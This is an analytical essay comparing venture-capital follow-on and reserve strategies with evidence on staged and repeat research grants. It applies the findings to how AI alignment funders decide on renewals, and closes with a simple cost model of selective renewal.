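Jason Shuman, a partner at the venture firm Primary, made a widely shared case for reserves in 2024. Tremendous' *Want to make that 3 or 4x fund an 8x?*, a post by an angel investor who keeps half of the available money in reserve, reports that Shuman studied more than 150 mature venture funds with strong returns. He split them into good funds, which returned 3.5 times their money on average, and great funds, which returned 18 times. The great funds kept around 40 percent in reserve, while the good ones kept less than 20 percent. The post concludes that the good funds could have become outstanding with a different reserve strategy.

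The main weakness of Shuman's comparison is that he chose his funds because they had done well. Follow-on investments concentrate a fund's money in fewer companies, so very good and very bad results both become more likely. A sample of successful funds includes only the very good results. Large reserves could be as common among the worst funds as among the best.

The great funds may also have followed on heavily because they already held a great company. A firm whose seed investment takes off has far more reason to use its pro rata rights, and more later rounds in which to use them. If Shuman measured reserves by what the funds eventually spent, their success would have caused part of the difference in reserves.

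Larger reserves can also explain only part of the gap between good funds and those that returned 18 times their money. A good fund might hold 20 percent in reserve and return 3.5 times its money. Even if all of that came from follow-ons, they would have returned 17.5 times the money put into them, and doubling the reserve to 40 percent at that same return would have raised the fund's multiple to 7. If the fund had started with a 10 percent reserve, raising it to 40 percent would have produced a multiple of at most 14. Reserves alone therefore could not have closed the gap, and most of it must come from better companies.

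Primary has a financial interest in the question, since firms that persuade limited partners to fund a large reserve collect fees on a larger fund. The Tremendous post gives a more personal reason to hold a reserve. The investor who wrote it made 11 first investments in 2022 and felt certain which companies would do best, but was wrong. Two years later, two likely winners had emerged. Here an early signal improved on the first impression, though neither company had yet paid its investors anything.

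Walk reached the opposite conclusion in July 2026. He used to accept that firms did at least slightly better by buying all of their pro rata shares than by buying none. He now rejects the evidence for this because venture capital has changed too much in the last five to ten years and the records were always incomplete. The same objections apply to any historical data in favour of small reserves, so his own case also rests on experience.

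Walk would replace the reserve with tools that were less common when he started. A firm that likes a company but thinks its price is too high can raise money from outside investors for that company alone, or later sell some of its own shares. It can also reinvest the proceeds of early sales. Homebrew did this to invest more than 120 percent of the capital in each of its first two funds. Walk worries less about dilution now because, at today's high valuations, companies sell a smaller share of themselves in each round.

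Popular new seed investments have become expensive too. Walker (2026), in *The Hottest Part of Seed Is a Great Way to Lose Money*, reports that the median valuation among the top 5 percent of seed rounds on Carta reached $174 million, up from $62 million a year earlier. For an investment at $174 million to return 50 times its cost, the company must reach a valuation of $8.7 billion, or more if it issues further shares. A fund whose next new investment is priced like that can justify paying a higher step-up on the companies it already holds.

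Past data may also omit many failed seed investments. AngelList's *Are Consensus Seed Rounds Better* (2025) criticises a study based on PitchBook because PitchBook often records a company's seed round only after the company becomes visible, so ordinary failures may never appear. The study also counted only companies that had been sold or listed, so most of its seed rounds were 10 to 15 years old.

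If the criticism is right, the records would make first investments look better than they were compared with follow-ons. Companies that reach a Series B are usually visible, so the records would include most of the bad follow-ons but only some of the bad seed investments. AngelList avoids this problem by recording rounds as they happen, but it has a rival dataset to promote, and its data cover only rounds on its own platform.

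### More startups instead

A fund without a reserve can write larger first cheques or back more startups. Farina and colleagues also simulated backing more startups, dividing the fund equally among them and making no follow-ons. Of 100,000 simulated funds with 100 companies, none returned less than 0.55 times its money, and with 300 companies none returned less than 0.8 times. Funds with more companies were more likely to double their money, but about as likely to return 5 or 10 times.

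The benefit of holding more companies depends on how large the biggest winners can be and on how well the firm picks. When Farina and colleagues assumed that no company could return more than 50 times its cost, the chance of doubling the fund peaked at about 40 companies and then fell. Firms that picked better than average gained most from holding many companies, while firms that picked badly had the best chance of avoiding a loss with a small portfolio.

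Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, examined 10,665 actual portfolios held by AngelList investors. Each additional company was associated with an increase of 0.09 percentage points in median IRR and 0.069 points in average IRR, so an investor with 100 companies earned 7 to 9 points more a year than an investor with one. The 61 percent of investors who held five companies or fewer had a median IRR of zero, compared with 9.1 percent for the rest.

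A larger portfolio should raise the median return, because most investors with few companies miss the rare big winner. It should not normally raise the average return, because startups drawn at random from the same pool have the same expected return however many an investor buys. One explanation Koh and Othman offer for why the average rose anyway is that investors with better judgement or more money also make more investments. If so, other investors would not get the same results just by making as many investments.

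The other explanation is that venture returns follow a very extreme power law. In a power law with exponent α, the chance of a return above a given multiple falls by a factor of 2^(α − 1) each time the multiple doubles. If α is 2, the chance halves, so each doubling adds the same amount to the average. If α is less than 2, each doubling adds more than the one before, and the average has no upper limit. A portfolio's average return then tends to rise with every company added, because each one is another chance at an enormous winner. But Farina and colleagues estimate α at 2.05 for the typical fund, just above 2, and real companies cannot grow without limit.

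Koh and Othman used paper values, mostly the price of each company's latest round, without adjusting for the better terms that later investors receive. Their study also compares AngelList's own Access Fund, which spreads money across many startups, favourably with other investments on the platform. AngelList stands to gain from the finding that people should buy more startups, because it offers them this fund.

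Othman (2019), in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, advised seed investors to put money into every credible deal, as an index fund buys every share. In ten-year simulations, fewer than 10 percent of investors beat this strategy, even when they had some skill. AngelList (2020) estimated that the strategy would beat roughly three quarters of early-stage venture funds. Othman also found that startups grow fastest right after the seed round and that growth slows from the second year. This favours first cheques over follow-ons, because later money misses the fastest growth. According to Wccftech's *Investing Blindly and Aggressively Works Better than Passing on Most Deals*, the advice did not carry over to later rounds.

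In September 2026 AngelList published Othman's article *The Impossibility of "Indexing" Seed*, whose title is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice. The 2019 report, as quoted by OC Startup Council, had already acknowledged that an investor who funded everyone would create many money-losing startups. Past returns come from startups that at least one investor had chosen, so they are a poor guide to the returns of startups that nobody chose.

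Othman's 2025 results on small cheques suggest that access to startups is a second difficulty. Suppose an investor offers the same amount to 100 startups, of which one returns 100 times the investment and the others just return the money. The investor gets back 1.99 times the total invested. If the winner accepts only half the offered amount, the multiple falls to 1.50 and the profit halves. *Indexing Venture and Other Fools' Errands*, an essay by the investor jordsnel, adds that rising entry prices reduce the gains from the winners that remain. A follow-on investment therefore has to beat what the fund could earn from the startups that would take its money, which is likely to be less than the average return on all seed investments.

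## What staged and repeat grants have achieved in research funding

A backer, a person or a project can have a run of good results, but a run for one does not guarantee a run for another. The evidence on venture funds is mostly about backers, and it helps limited partners decide which venture firm to trust. A grant-maker that renews funding for a person or project is betting that people who did well will do so again, or that a project that started well can make good use of more money.

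Studies of grants to small firms have found that first grants achieve more than later ones. The step-up rule implies the opposite, because good news does not make a grant more expensive, as it does a venture investment. If another year of the same work costs as much as the first, the price step-up is 1, and any encouraging result would make a renewal a better bet than a new project that looks as promising as the old one did at the start.

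### Founders with an earlier success

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) tested whether founders repeat their results. The study covered 8,753 founders of 3,796 venture-backed companies, and 708 of these founders had started more than one such company. A company counted as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007.

After adjustment for industry, year, location and the investors' experience, the estimated chance of success was 20.9 percent for first-time founders, 21.8 percent for founders whose earlier company had failed, and 30.3 percent for those whose earlier company had succeeded. Experience alone therefore added less than one percentage point, while an earlier success added about nine. Even so, about 70 percent of the successful founders' next companies did not go public.

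Some of the founders' success came from timing. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 percent eventually went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. Founders who had picked a good industry and year tended to do so again, which suggests their timing was not only luck. But this link was no longer significant once Gompers and colleagues adjusted for the industry and year of the second company, so it may come mainly from the internet and biotechnology booms.

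Founders with good timing also later outperformed others in the same industry and year. Gompers and colleagues suggest that staff and customers are more willing to join a founder with a record, which improves the founder's chances. If so, the first success partly causes the second, and the record overstates the founder's ability.

In the study, experienced venture firms did better than inexperienced ones with first-time founders (20.9 against 14.3 percent), but about equally well with founders who had already succeeded (32.2 against 31.6 percent). The backer's judgement seems to matter less when founders have a public record. Founders also did about nine percentage points better when an investor in their old company invested in the new one too. This is the closest the study comes to a renewal, and it suggests that earlier backers know something useful about the people they have funded.

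Across 6,319 financings, a founder's earlier success had no significant effect on the company's valuation, although less experienced venture firms paid more for it. Successful founders were about 1.45 times as likely as first-time founders to take a company public, and investors paid a similar price for their companies. This makes them a bargain under the step-up rule, at least in the years up to 2000.

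### Telling the money from the winner

Funders choose the applicants they think best, so winners would probably do better than losers even if the money did nothing. Suppose ten scientists apply and a panel funds the top three. Without grants, the best would write 10 papers, the second best 9, and so on down to 1. Each grant adds 2 papers. The winners then average 11 papers and the losers 4, a gap of 7, although the grants added only 2.

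A cutoff comparison uses only applicants close to the funding line. The third-ranked scientist narrowly won a grant and writes 10 papers, while the fourth narrowly lost and writes 7. Among the other scientists, output falls steadily by one paper per rank, so one paper of that gap reflects the difference in rank. The remaining two are the effect of the grant.

The method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, works only if nobody can move a favoured applicant across the cutoff. It also needs many applicants, because two people near one cutoff may differ by chance. The result applies to borderline applicants, and the top-ranked scientist might gain much more or much less from a grant. If rejected applicants find money elsewhere, the comparison measures the effect of winning this particular grant, which may be far smaller than the effect of having any funding.

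### A small first grant and a large second one

The American government's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme gives research grants to small firms in two steps and takes no shares in return. In 2013 a Phase 1 grant paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. Winners could then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million over two years.

In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) compared applicants just above and just below the award cutoff in the Department of Energy's part of the programme. She found that a Phase 1 grant about doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. In an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), she estimated that chance at 10 percent without the grant and 19 percent with it. The grant probably did not work by showing investors that the firm was good, and its effects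 were stronger for firms that had more trouble raising money.

Howell's (2019) report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, gives more detail on both phases. Its Phase 1 data cover 5,021 applications to 428 competitions between 1995 and 2013. Competitions averaged 11 applicants and fewer than two winners, and the officials who ranked the firms did not know where the cutoff would fall.

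Phase 2 had too few applicants in each competition for a cutoff comparison, so Howell compared winners with losers without adjusting for rank. This method overstates the grant's effect if the winners were already better firms.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest grant in 2013 | $150,000 | $1 million |
| Method | Cutoff comparison | Winners against losers |
| Average citations to a firm's later patents | 12 | 20 |
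| Estimated effect of the grant on them | +250% | +100% |
| Extra citations per $100,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Employees | +19% | No significant effect |
| Payroll | +29% | No significant effect |
| Revenue | +15% | No significant effect |

By this rough measure, a dollar of Phase 1 money produced ten times as many patent citations as a dollar of Phase 2 money. Howell notes that the effect of Phase 2 on patents shrank and became insignificant when the sample included firms that had won before.

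The ratio of ten is probably too high, because some Phase 1 winners also won Phase 2 and the larger grant may explain part of their results. If a third won both, the average Phase 1 winner received about $480,000 in total, and the gain would be about 6 citations per $100,000, still three times the Phase 2 figure. The prospect of Phase 2 may also draw better firms into Phase 1, a benefit not included in either column.

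In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, Howell reports that almost 40 percent of firms that won a first (Phase 1) grant did not apply for a second (Phase 2), and that she found adverse selection among those that did. Applying can occupy one or two employees for two months, so a firm with better options has good reason not to apply. A seed fund faces the same adverse selection if it can easily buy its full share only in weak companies.

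Officials' rankings of applicants also did not predict which firms would do well, much as the scores that partners gave startups in Kerr and colleagues' study barely correlated with returns. This favours making many small first grants, because a funder that cannot recognise the best applicants in advance has to fund applicants to find out which are best. *The causal effects of R&D grants* used the same method on a European Union programme modelled on SBIR and found sizeable effects on innovation, survival and later private investment, so the American results were not peculiar to one department.

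### Firms that keep winning

Some firms win many SBIR awards, often for unrelated projects. Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, found that firms with SBIR awards grew faster over a decade than similar firms without them, but only in regions with substantial venture capital activity. Firms with several awards did no better than firms with one.

Lerner compared each winner with a similar firm, so hidden differences in quality could have biased the results. A firm that has convinced several panels is probably better than one that has convinced a single panel, which should have made repeat winners look better. If repeat winners are instead firms that cannot raise money elsewhere, the bias would have made them look worse.

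Howell's cutoff comparison largely avoids this problem and points in the same direction. Each earlier award reduced the effect of a new one on patent citations by 20 percent. If the reductions compound, a firm with five earlier awards gained about a third as much as a first-time winner. Howell excluded firms that had already won from the same two offices, so these earlier awards came from elsewhere in the federal programme. The number of earlier awards was also the strongest predictor of a high rank, although 38 awards moved a firm up by only nearly one place. Officials therefore slightly preferred the firms that gained least from a new award.

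Critics call some repeat winners "mills", meaning firms that take part for years, sometimes decades, but earn little from customers or other government contracts (Schonander, 2026). The satellite company Viasat was also a long-term winner, but it used its SBIR awards to develop products that later won hundreds of millions of dollars in defence contracts. A cap on the number of awards would have stopped some mills, but might also have stopped Viasat.

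Growth and patents may also be the wrong measures of the programme's success. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) reviewed four decades of research on the programme and found that the firms it funds pursue very different strategies from venture-backed companies. They argue that the programme suits small, well-defined and risky projects whose benefits go largely to others. A firm that does such work well could deserve many awards without ever growing, and a study of its payroll would not measure the benefit.

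### Managers who can stop a project

The Department of Energy also runs the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which works more like a venture firm. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) reports that ARPA-E staff can abandon a project, cut it back, or expand its budget or timeline. Most public funders leave researchers alone until the grant runs out. According to *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* in Physics Today, a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

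This design should avoid part of the trouble with Phase 2. An SBIR official sees only the firms that apply again, whereas an ARPA-E manager follows every project and can offer more money to a team that has not asked for it. Goldstein and Kearney describe how managers used these powers, but their study has no funding cutoff that would allow a comparison of winners and losers, so it cannot show whether the cancelled projects would have failed or whether the extended ones needed the extra money. Goldstein told Physics Today that it was wrong to assume the agency's risky projects would do worse than safer research. Even if she is right, good project selection could explain this just as well as good management.

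Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a programme that the American aid agency USAID ran from 2010, gave grants to find ways of helping people in poor countries. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, DIV gave small grants for pilots and larger ones to innovations that had already been tested. USAID (2022) reports that DIV had spent $172 million on 252 awards, chosen from 11,762 applications, and had produced $17 of social benefit for every dollar.

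The 17-to-1 figure comes from a study by the economist Michael Kremer and others. Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) explains the method, which it applies to a similar fund. Analysts add up the benefits of the few innovations that matured fastest and divide the total by the cost of the whole portfolio. This counts the other innovations as worthless, so the result is a lower bound on the return.

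The figure is a lower bound only if the estimated benefits are right and the innovations would not have spread without DIV's money. CSIS's *Donor Funding Models for Innovation* notes that it rests on five investments, so one wrong estimate could change it a lot. USAID's earlier *DIV 10 Year Look Back Report* gave a return of only 5 to 1 on $149 million. The researchers also had an interest in the result. Kremer, Gallant and colleagues (2023) disclose that Kremer was DIV's scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations. He now chairs the board of the DIV Fund, DIV's independent successor.

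Even an accurate ratio would not show that tiers work, because it compares the whole programme's benefits with its cost. It does not compare the second grants with the first, or with what the same money would have achieved in new pilots. Kremer and Thomas report in *Which Development Innovations Scale* that a handful of innovations drive the returns of such portfolios, as they do in venture funds. Finding these successes early is therefore valuable, but they may need little help from the original funder once others have noticed them. Cheney (2023) reports in *How USAID's Development Innovation Ventures plans to spend $45M* that the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for DIV to expand the most promising projects it had already backed.

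### How one grant leads to another

A scientist who wins grant after grant may be unusually good, or may keep winning because of the first grant. The sociologist Robert Merton called the way success brings more success the Matthew effect. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, measured it in the Netherlands by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. Recent PhDs there compete for an early-career grant of €250,000 and can later apply for a mid-career grant of up to €800,000.

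| | Just missed the early grant | Just won the early grant |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Won it, among those who applied | 25% | 44% |
| Held a full professorship in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

The third row follows from the first two. If the narrow losers had applied for mid-career grants as often as the narrow winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won one, instead of 10 percent. So between a third and a half of the gap in mid-career grants came from losers who did not try again. Bol and colleagues found that these scientists had not left academia or the country, and suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came to winning.

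The rest of the gap arose because early winners who applied succeeded more often. The early grant did not give narrow winners more publications or citations than narrow losers, so they did not have a stronger record to show reviewers. The earlier award may have impressed reviewers, or the grant may have given winners time to write better proposals. After eight years, narrow winners had received about €180,000 more than narrow losers, not counting the first grant.

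A newer British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found a similar pattern. Winners of early-career medical grants later received more research income than non-winners, but their academic output did not differ overall. However, women who won gained more citations than women who did not.

These results weaken the case for using past grants as a sign of merit. A funder that renews scientists because other funders backed them may be repeating a nearly random decision. *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods* cites evidence that the top 1 percent of researchers hold about 10 percent of project funding at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* accepts that better scientists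 should win more but suggests that the concentration may exceed real differences in quality. How much this concentration wastes depends on how much less another grant adds in a well-funded laboratory than in a poorly funded one, which cutoff comparisons of early-career scientists cannot measure.

### Scientists who were narrowly rejected

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied the effects of rejection by comparing 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed one. The two groups had not differed significantly beforehand on any of eleven measures, including earlier publications.

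Narrowly missing an NIH grant raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. Those who stayed published as many papers as the narrow winners, and their papers were cited more often. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers ranked among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for the winners.

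The weakest of the rejected scientists might have given up, leaving a stronger group behind. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed winners who had written many papers but few highly cited ones, until both groups had lost the same proportion. The rejected group still did better, which suggests that rejection itself improved some scientists' work. The study could not identify how, but changes of topic, collaborators or institution did not explain the difference.

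If about an eighth of a group leaves and the rest produce a fifth more highly cited papers, the group produces about as many as before, so this result is not a reason for funders to reject more people. The grants averaged $1.3 million, but in the first five years the rejected scientists received only about $290,000 less from the NIH than the winners. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a modest difference in funding, and it cannot show what would happen to scientists who received nothing.

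### First money against later money

The evidence that first grants achieve more than later ones comes mainly from one programme, SBIR. Howell's work on Phase 2, her finding about earlier awards and Lerner's study all concern it, so their results may reflect its rules more than anything general about renewals. A Phase 2 grant could be nearly seven times the size of a Phase 1 grant, so its weaker effect per dollar may mean only that a small firm cannot use $1 million as productively as its first $150,000. A second grant of $150,000 might have done as well as the first.

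Other sources of money probably explain some of the weakness too. Few investors will fund an untested idea before the first grant. After a good result, some firms can raise venture capital, so a second grant largely replaces money they would have found anyway. Investors have already turned down many of the firms that still need the grant. A renewal would have the most effect on projects that have done well but have no other backer. Such projects are common where the benefits go to the public and there is nothing to sell.

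The studies disagree about whether even a first grant improves results. Howell found large gains for small firms, but Bol and colleagues found none in the output of Dutch scientists. The American scientists who narrowly won grants wrote less-cited papers than those who narrowly lost. One possible explanation is that university researchers may have salaries, laboratories and other grants to fall back on, while a young firm may have nothing else. Howell's finding that grants helped most where money was scarce supports this explanation. But patents and papers are different measures, which may also explain part of the contrast.

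The Dutch and American results also differ on how long the benefit of an early win lasts. The funding gap between narrow winners and losers kept widening for eight years in the Dutch data but disappeared in the second five years in the American data. The American comparison follows scientists who stayed in the NIH system, while the Dutch one includes those who stopped applying, who account for much of the gap. If this explains the different results, the lasting damage falls mainly on people who give up after one rejection.

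The studies of scientists each compare people who won an early grant with people who did not, so none of them tests the effect of a renewal. Howell's work on Phase 2 compares winners and losers of a second grant, but not at a funding cutoff, so differences between the firms may explain part of the result. A cutoff test of renewals would need a funder that scores several hundred applications, funds strictly by score down to a cutoff, and then follows the projects on both sides.

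## When alignment funders should renew and enlarge grants

Alignment researchers who do not work for an AI company depend on a small group of funders, and in late 2026 that group is changing. One fund that had backed early projects since 2017 is closing. A British government programme will probably not hold the second round it had promised, and a new platform plans to announce its first grants in October. Some funders review returning projects more lightly than new applicants, while others give them no advantage.

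### How funders decide on renewals

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, its 2025 invitation to technical researchers, offered about $40 million over five months for anything from credits for using AI models to seed funding for new research organisations. Coefficient Giving also funds training, media and other work that helps the field grow, through grants that average about $300,000 and often run for several years, according to *Open call*, a UC Santa Cruz notice to its researchers.

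According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the staff member responsible for a grant commonly asks for updates every six months. As the grant nears its end, staff investigate again, much as they did the first time but with a focus on progress since then. An investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though renewals can be quicker. Some teams want senior staff to approve a grant opportunity before the investigation starts, but they often skip this step if a renewal is not significantly larger than the last grant.

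A project that asks for the same amount again faces fewer checks than one that asks for more. This saves time and directs scrutiny to growth, where more money is at stake. But an average project may continue for years because renewing it takes less justification than starting a new one.

Staff base the renewal decision on the check-ins and the new investigation, and written reports play almost no part. Some grantees must report to a partner foundation for legal reasons, but Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that its staff typically never see these reports. An investigator who also recommended the first grant may want to defend that choice, as venture partners do when a weak company needs another round.

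The organisation's most detailed renewal rules come from its farm animal welfare team, and its AI teams may work differently. In *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, the team asks for a list of achievements, goals for the next two years and a budget. Grantees may send a lower and a higher budget, as long as the lower is no larger than their current budget. If a group that has been spending $400,000 over two years sends budgets of $400,000 and $900,000, the team can decide whether to renew at all, and separately weigh the extra $500,000 against two or three first grants of $200,000.

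The same team's grants for one-off projects usually cannot be renewed. When the team decides against renewing a renewable grant, it often pays for one more year at the same annual level, though it does not guarantee this exit grant. It also makes a few "experimental" grants of up to $300,000 and two years, which need no budget, involve one check-in and cannot be renewed. Both sides know from the start that these grants will end, so the end of funding doesn't signal that the project has failed.

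The Long-Term Future Fund gave small grants to people with early projects. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, or a little over $40,000 on average. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the fund's departing head gives three main reasons for closing it. The managers have other work they consider more valuable, many other funders now fund AI safety, and the unusual grants he liked best created legal risk for the charity behind the fund.

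Researchers do not seem to have won renewals easily from the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund once published a disguised list of grants that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, and the list included a six-month stipend to continue independent AI safety research.

The fund's head decided against giving its name to a new team because he thinks its record mostly reflects particular people's judgement. Research on venture capital supports him, since results seem to follow individual partners more than firms. EA Funds has instead started the Transformative AI Fund, with a new team and about $1 million. It generally expects to make grants below $150,000, with few above $300,000 and none above about $1 million. Established organisations will have to look to larger funders, so the new fund relies on others to support its successful grantees as they grow.

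Up to three quarters of the old fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expects participating funders to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with further rounds about every three months. Evaluators rank projects and state how much each should receive before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders can make their own lists or follow evaluators they trust. Renewals and new projects compete in the same list, with no share reserved for either.

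The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make. It expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including some for climate change and animal welfare. Past grantees must apply again, and SFF warns them not to take an earlier grant as a sign that they will get another. It also appoints new recommenders for each round, who may disagree with those who backed a project before.

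SFF moves quickly at the first step because trusted individuals called speculators can approve a grant before the main round, which takes six to eight months. A speculation grant also guarantees the project a place in that round, and over 95 percent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays in smaller steps. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and total about £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000. Under the terms in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute pays monthly, after the work, against reports on milestones. If a team cannot finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. A team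 that needs more can apply with a reason, a budget and an assessment of the likely impact, but the institute does not guarantee more funding.

Monthly payment makes it easy to stop a project that is failing to deliver. But milestones set at the start mostly show whether a team did what it proposed, and a team can meet all of them without finding anything useful.

The best projects cannot count on a second grant from the same programme. In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round, and the institute said applications would open in the summer. The institute now says on the page for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, so some of the first 60 may already need another funder.

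Training programmes make renewal decisions about people. MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors for a few months, lets some participants continue in an extension. By then the mentors have watched the participants work and know more about them than they could learn from an application. In MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, participants learn grant-making. They assess possible topics, process proposals and try to interest researchers in neglected work.

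### What became of earlier grants

Outsiders can usually see what work alignment funders paid for, but seldom the results. For example, Coefficient Giving publishes the purpose of each grant and its reasons for making it, normally before there are any results.

In 2021, the forecaster Nuño Sempere reviewed about two dozen grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019, relying largely on public information. He judged that roughly half had gone at least as well as expected, and could not reach a verdict on about a quarter. These are one person's ratings from several years ago, and they do not show what the grantees would have done without the money. To estimate that, he would have needed to compare the grantees with similar applicants the fund rejected, as the cutoff studies of scientists do.

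Even perfect ratings of two dozen grants would be weak evidence about a fund that hopes for rare successes. EA Funds expects most of its new fund's grants to achieve little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for the rest. If each grant had a 1 in 20 chance of being valuable, a fund that made 20 grants would have a 36 percent chance of funding no valuable projects. At the same rate, 820 grants would include about 41 valuable projects on average, so a review of the Long-Term Future Fund's whole history would be much more informative.

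The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records allow a different check, because speculators decide quickly on a project before recommenders assess it more slowly. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists at least $0.59 million that speculators had given to organisations beyond what recommenders, a few months later, thought those organisations should receive. Neither group knew how the projects would turn out, so the gap measures disagreement rather than error.

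### Where the comparison with venture capital breaks down

Unlike a venture firm, a grant-maker doesn't pay a higher price after good news, but it also has no share price to learn from. When a new investor pays three times the seed price, an outsider has backed the venture firm's judgement with money. The nearest equivalent for a grant-maker is another funder offering to pay part of a renewal.

Limited partners in a bad venture fund will know it was bad within about a decade, once the fund has sold its shares and they see what they earned. A donor to a badly run alignment fund might never find out, because when research prevents an AI system from causing harm, nobody observes the harm it prevented.

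Early signals are also harder to read. After a year, a startup may have customers, while an alignment project may have a paper, some code or a few newly trained researchers. People in the field disagree about which lines of research matter, so the same paper can persuade one evaluator but not another. SFF tells applicants that new recommenders may judge their work differently, so a project may lose its funding because the panel changed, even if its work has not got worse.

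An alignment project that loses a funder has fewer others to approach than a startup that loses an investor, and the funders overlap. Tallinn finances SFF and is also taking part in Lightcone Commons, along with Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing and whose managers will help evaluate the applications. Other funders could quickly learn that one has refused a project, or might refuse it for the same reasons. A funder who wants to leave therefore has good reason to explain why and to pay for a transition.

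Renewals also help create the success they reward, much as an early grant helped Dutch scientists win later ones. An alignment team with three grants in a row will probably have produced more than an equally able team with one. The funder may then mistake the effect of its money for evidence that it chose well. Venture money can also help a company succeed, but eventually a buyer has to decide what the company is worth.

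Much of this does not apply to companies that sell shares. The Alignment Project gives nonprofits and universities grants, but it offers companies venture capital from private investors in exchange for shares. SFF may likewise give a company either a grant or an investment. For these investors the step-up rule applies again, at least to the financial return. But the share price reflects expected profits, which may have little to do with safety. A method that every AI developer could copy for free might be very valuable without ever raising its inventor's share price. An investor with philanthropic aims would still have to judge the safety benefit separately, but could use any gains to fund more research.

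### Twenty projects and a second funder

The gain from selective renewal can be large. Suppose a funder gives 20 projects first grants of $200,000 each, and one of the projects will prove valuable. After a year, that project and three others look equally promising. Completing a project costs another $1 million.

The first grants cost $4 million. Completing all 20 projects would cost another $20 million, bringing the total to $24 million for one valuable project. Completing only the four that look good would cost another $4 million, bringing the total to $8 million.

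This assumes that the valuable project is certain to look good after a year. If signals are unreliable, the funder will sometimes drop it. The table shows the average cost of a valuable project when the funder always renews four projects.

| Chance that the valuable project is among the four | Cost per valuable project, renewing four | Cost per valuable project, completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8 million | $24 million |
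| 60% | $13.3 million | $24 million |
| 33% | $24 million | $24 million |
| 20% (four chosen at random) | $40 million | $24 million |

Selecting four projects is better than completing all of them if the valuable one has more than a 1 in 3 chance of being selected, so selection would do harm only if the signals were very poor. But a funder whose evaluators strongly disagree about what counts as progress cannot be sure that the chance of selecting the valuable project is closer to 100 percent than to 33 percent.

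Now suppose other funders would complete a good-looking project with probability q. The funder's grant displaces any money they would have given, which is called replacement funding. If the funder spends $4 million to complete the four good-looking projects, one of which is valuable, the expected gain is 1 − q valuable projects, because others would have completed the valuable one anyway with probability q.

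The funder could instead spend the $4 million on 20 new first grants and leave the completion to others. One of the 20 is valuable, and others complete it with probability q, so the expected gain is q. Spending the same money on renewals gains 1 − q. First grants are therefore better when q is above 0.5, and at a q of 0.8 they gain four times as much.

Unlike some other changes, an unreliable signal does not shift this balance, because both strategies lose valuable projects that look bad.

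| Change to the example | q at which first grants become better |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Completing a project costs $500,000 | 0.67 |
| Completing a project costs $2 million | 0.33 |
| Eight projects look good instead of four | 0.33 |
| Others would have made three in ten of the first grants | 0.59 |

The most important assumption is that the other funders' money has no better use. If it does, a renewal that they would have paid for is not wasted, because it frees their money for something else. A first grant that draws in their money, on the other hand, takes it away from something else. Let w be the value of a dollar in their next-best use, as a share of its value in completing a good-looking project. The renewal dollar is then worth (1 − q) + qw and the first-grant dollar q(1 − w). They are equal when

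q = 1 / (2 × (1 − w))

If w is a quarter, first grants are better only when q is above 0.67. If w is a half or more, first grants are never better, even if others are certain to pay. A funder that treats other donors' money as free will therefore make too many first grants.

Both q and w depend on how much money is available. When later funding is plentiful, other funders are likely to fund a good project to completion, and their next-best use for the money is probably poor. When it is scarce, few projects find a second funder, and those who do fund them give up good alternatives. The case for first grants is therefore strongest when funding is plentiful relative to the number of good projects, and weakest when it is scarce.

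### Finding out whether others will pay

A funder can do better than guessing q if it waits for others to decide and renews only when they decline. If others complete half of the promising projects, the funder's average cost per valuable project falls from $8 million to $6 million.

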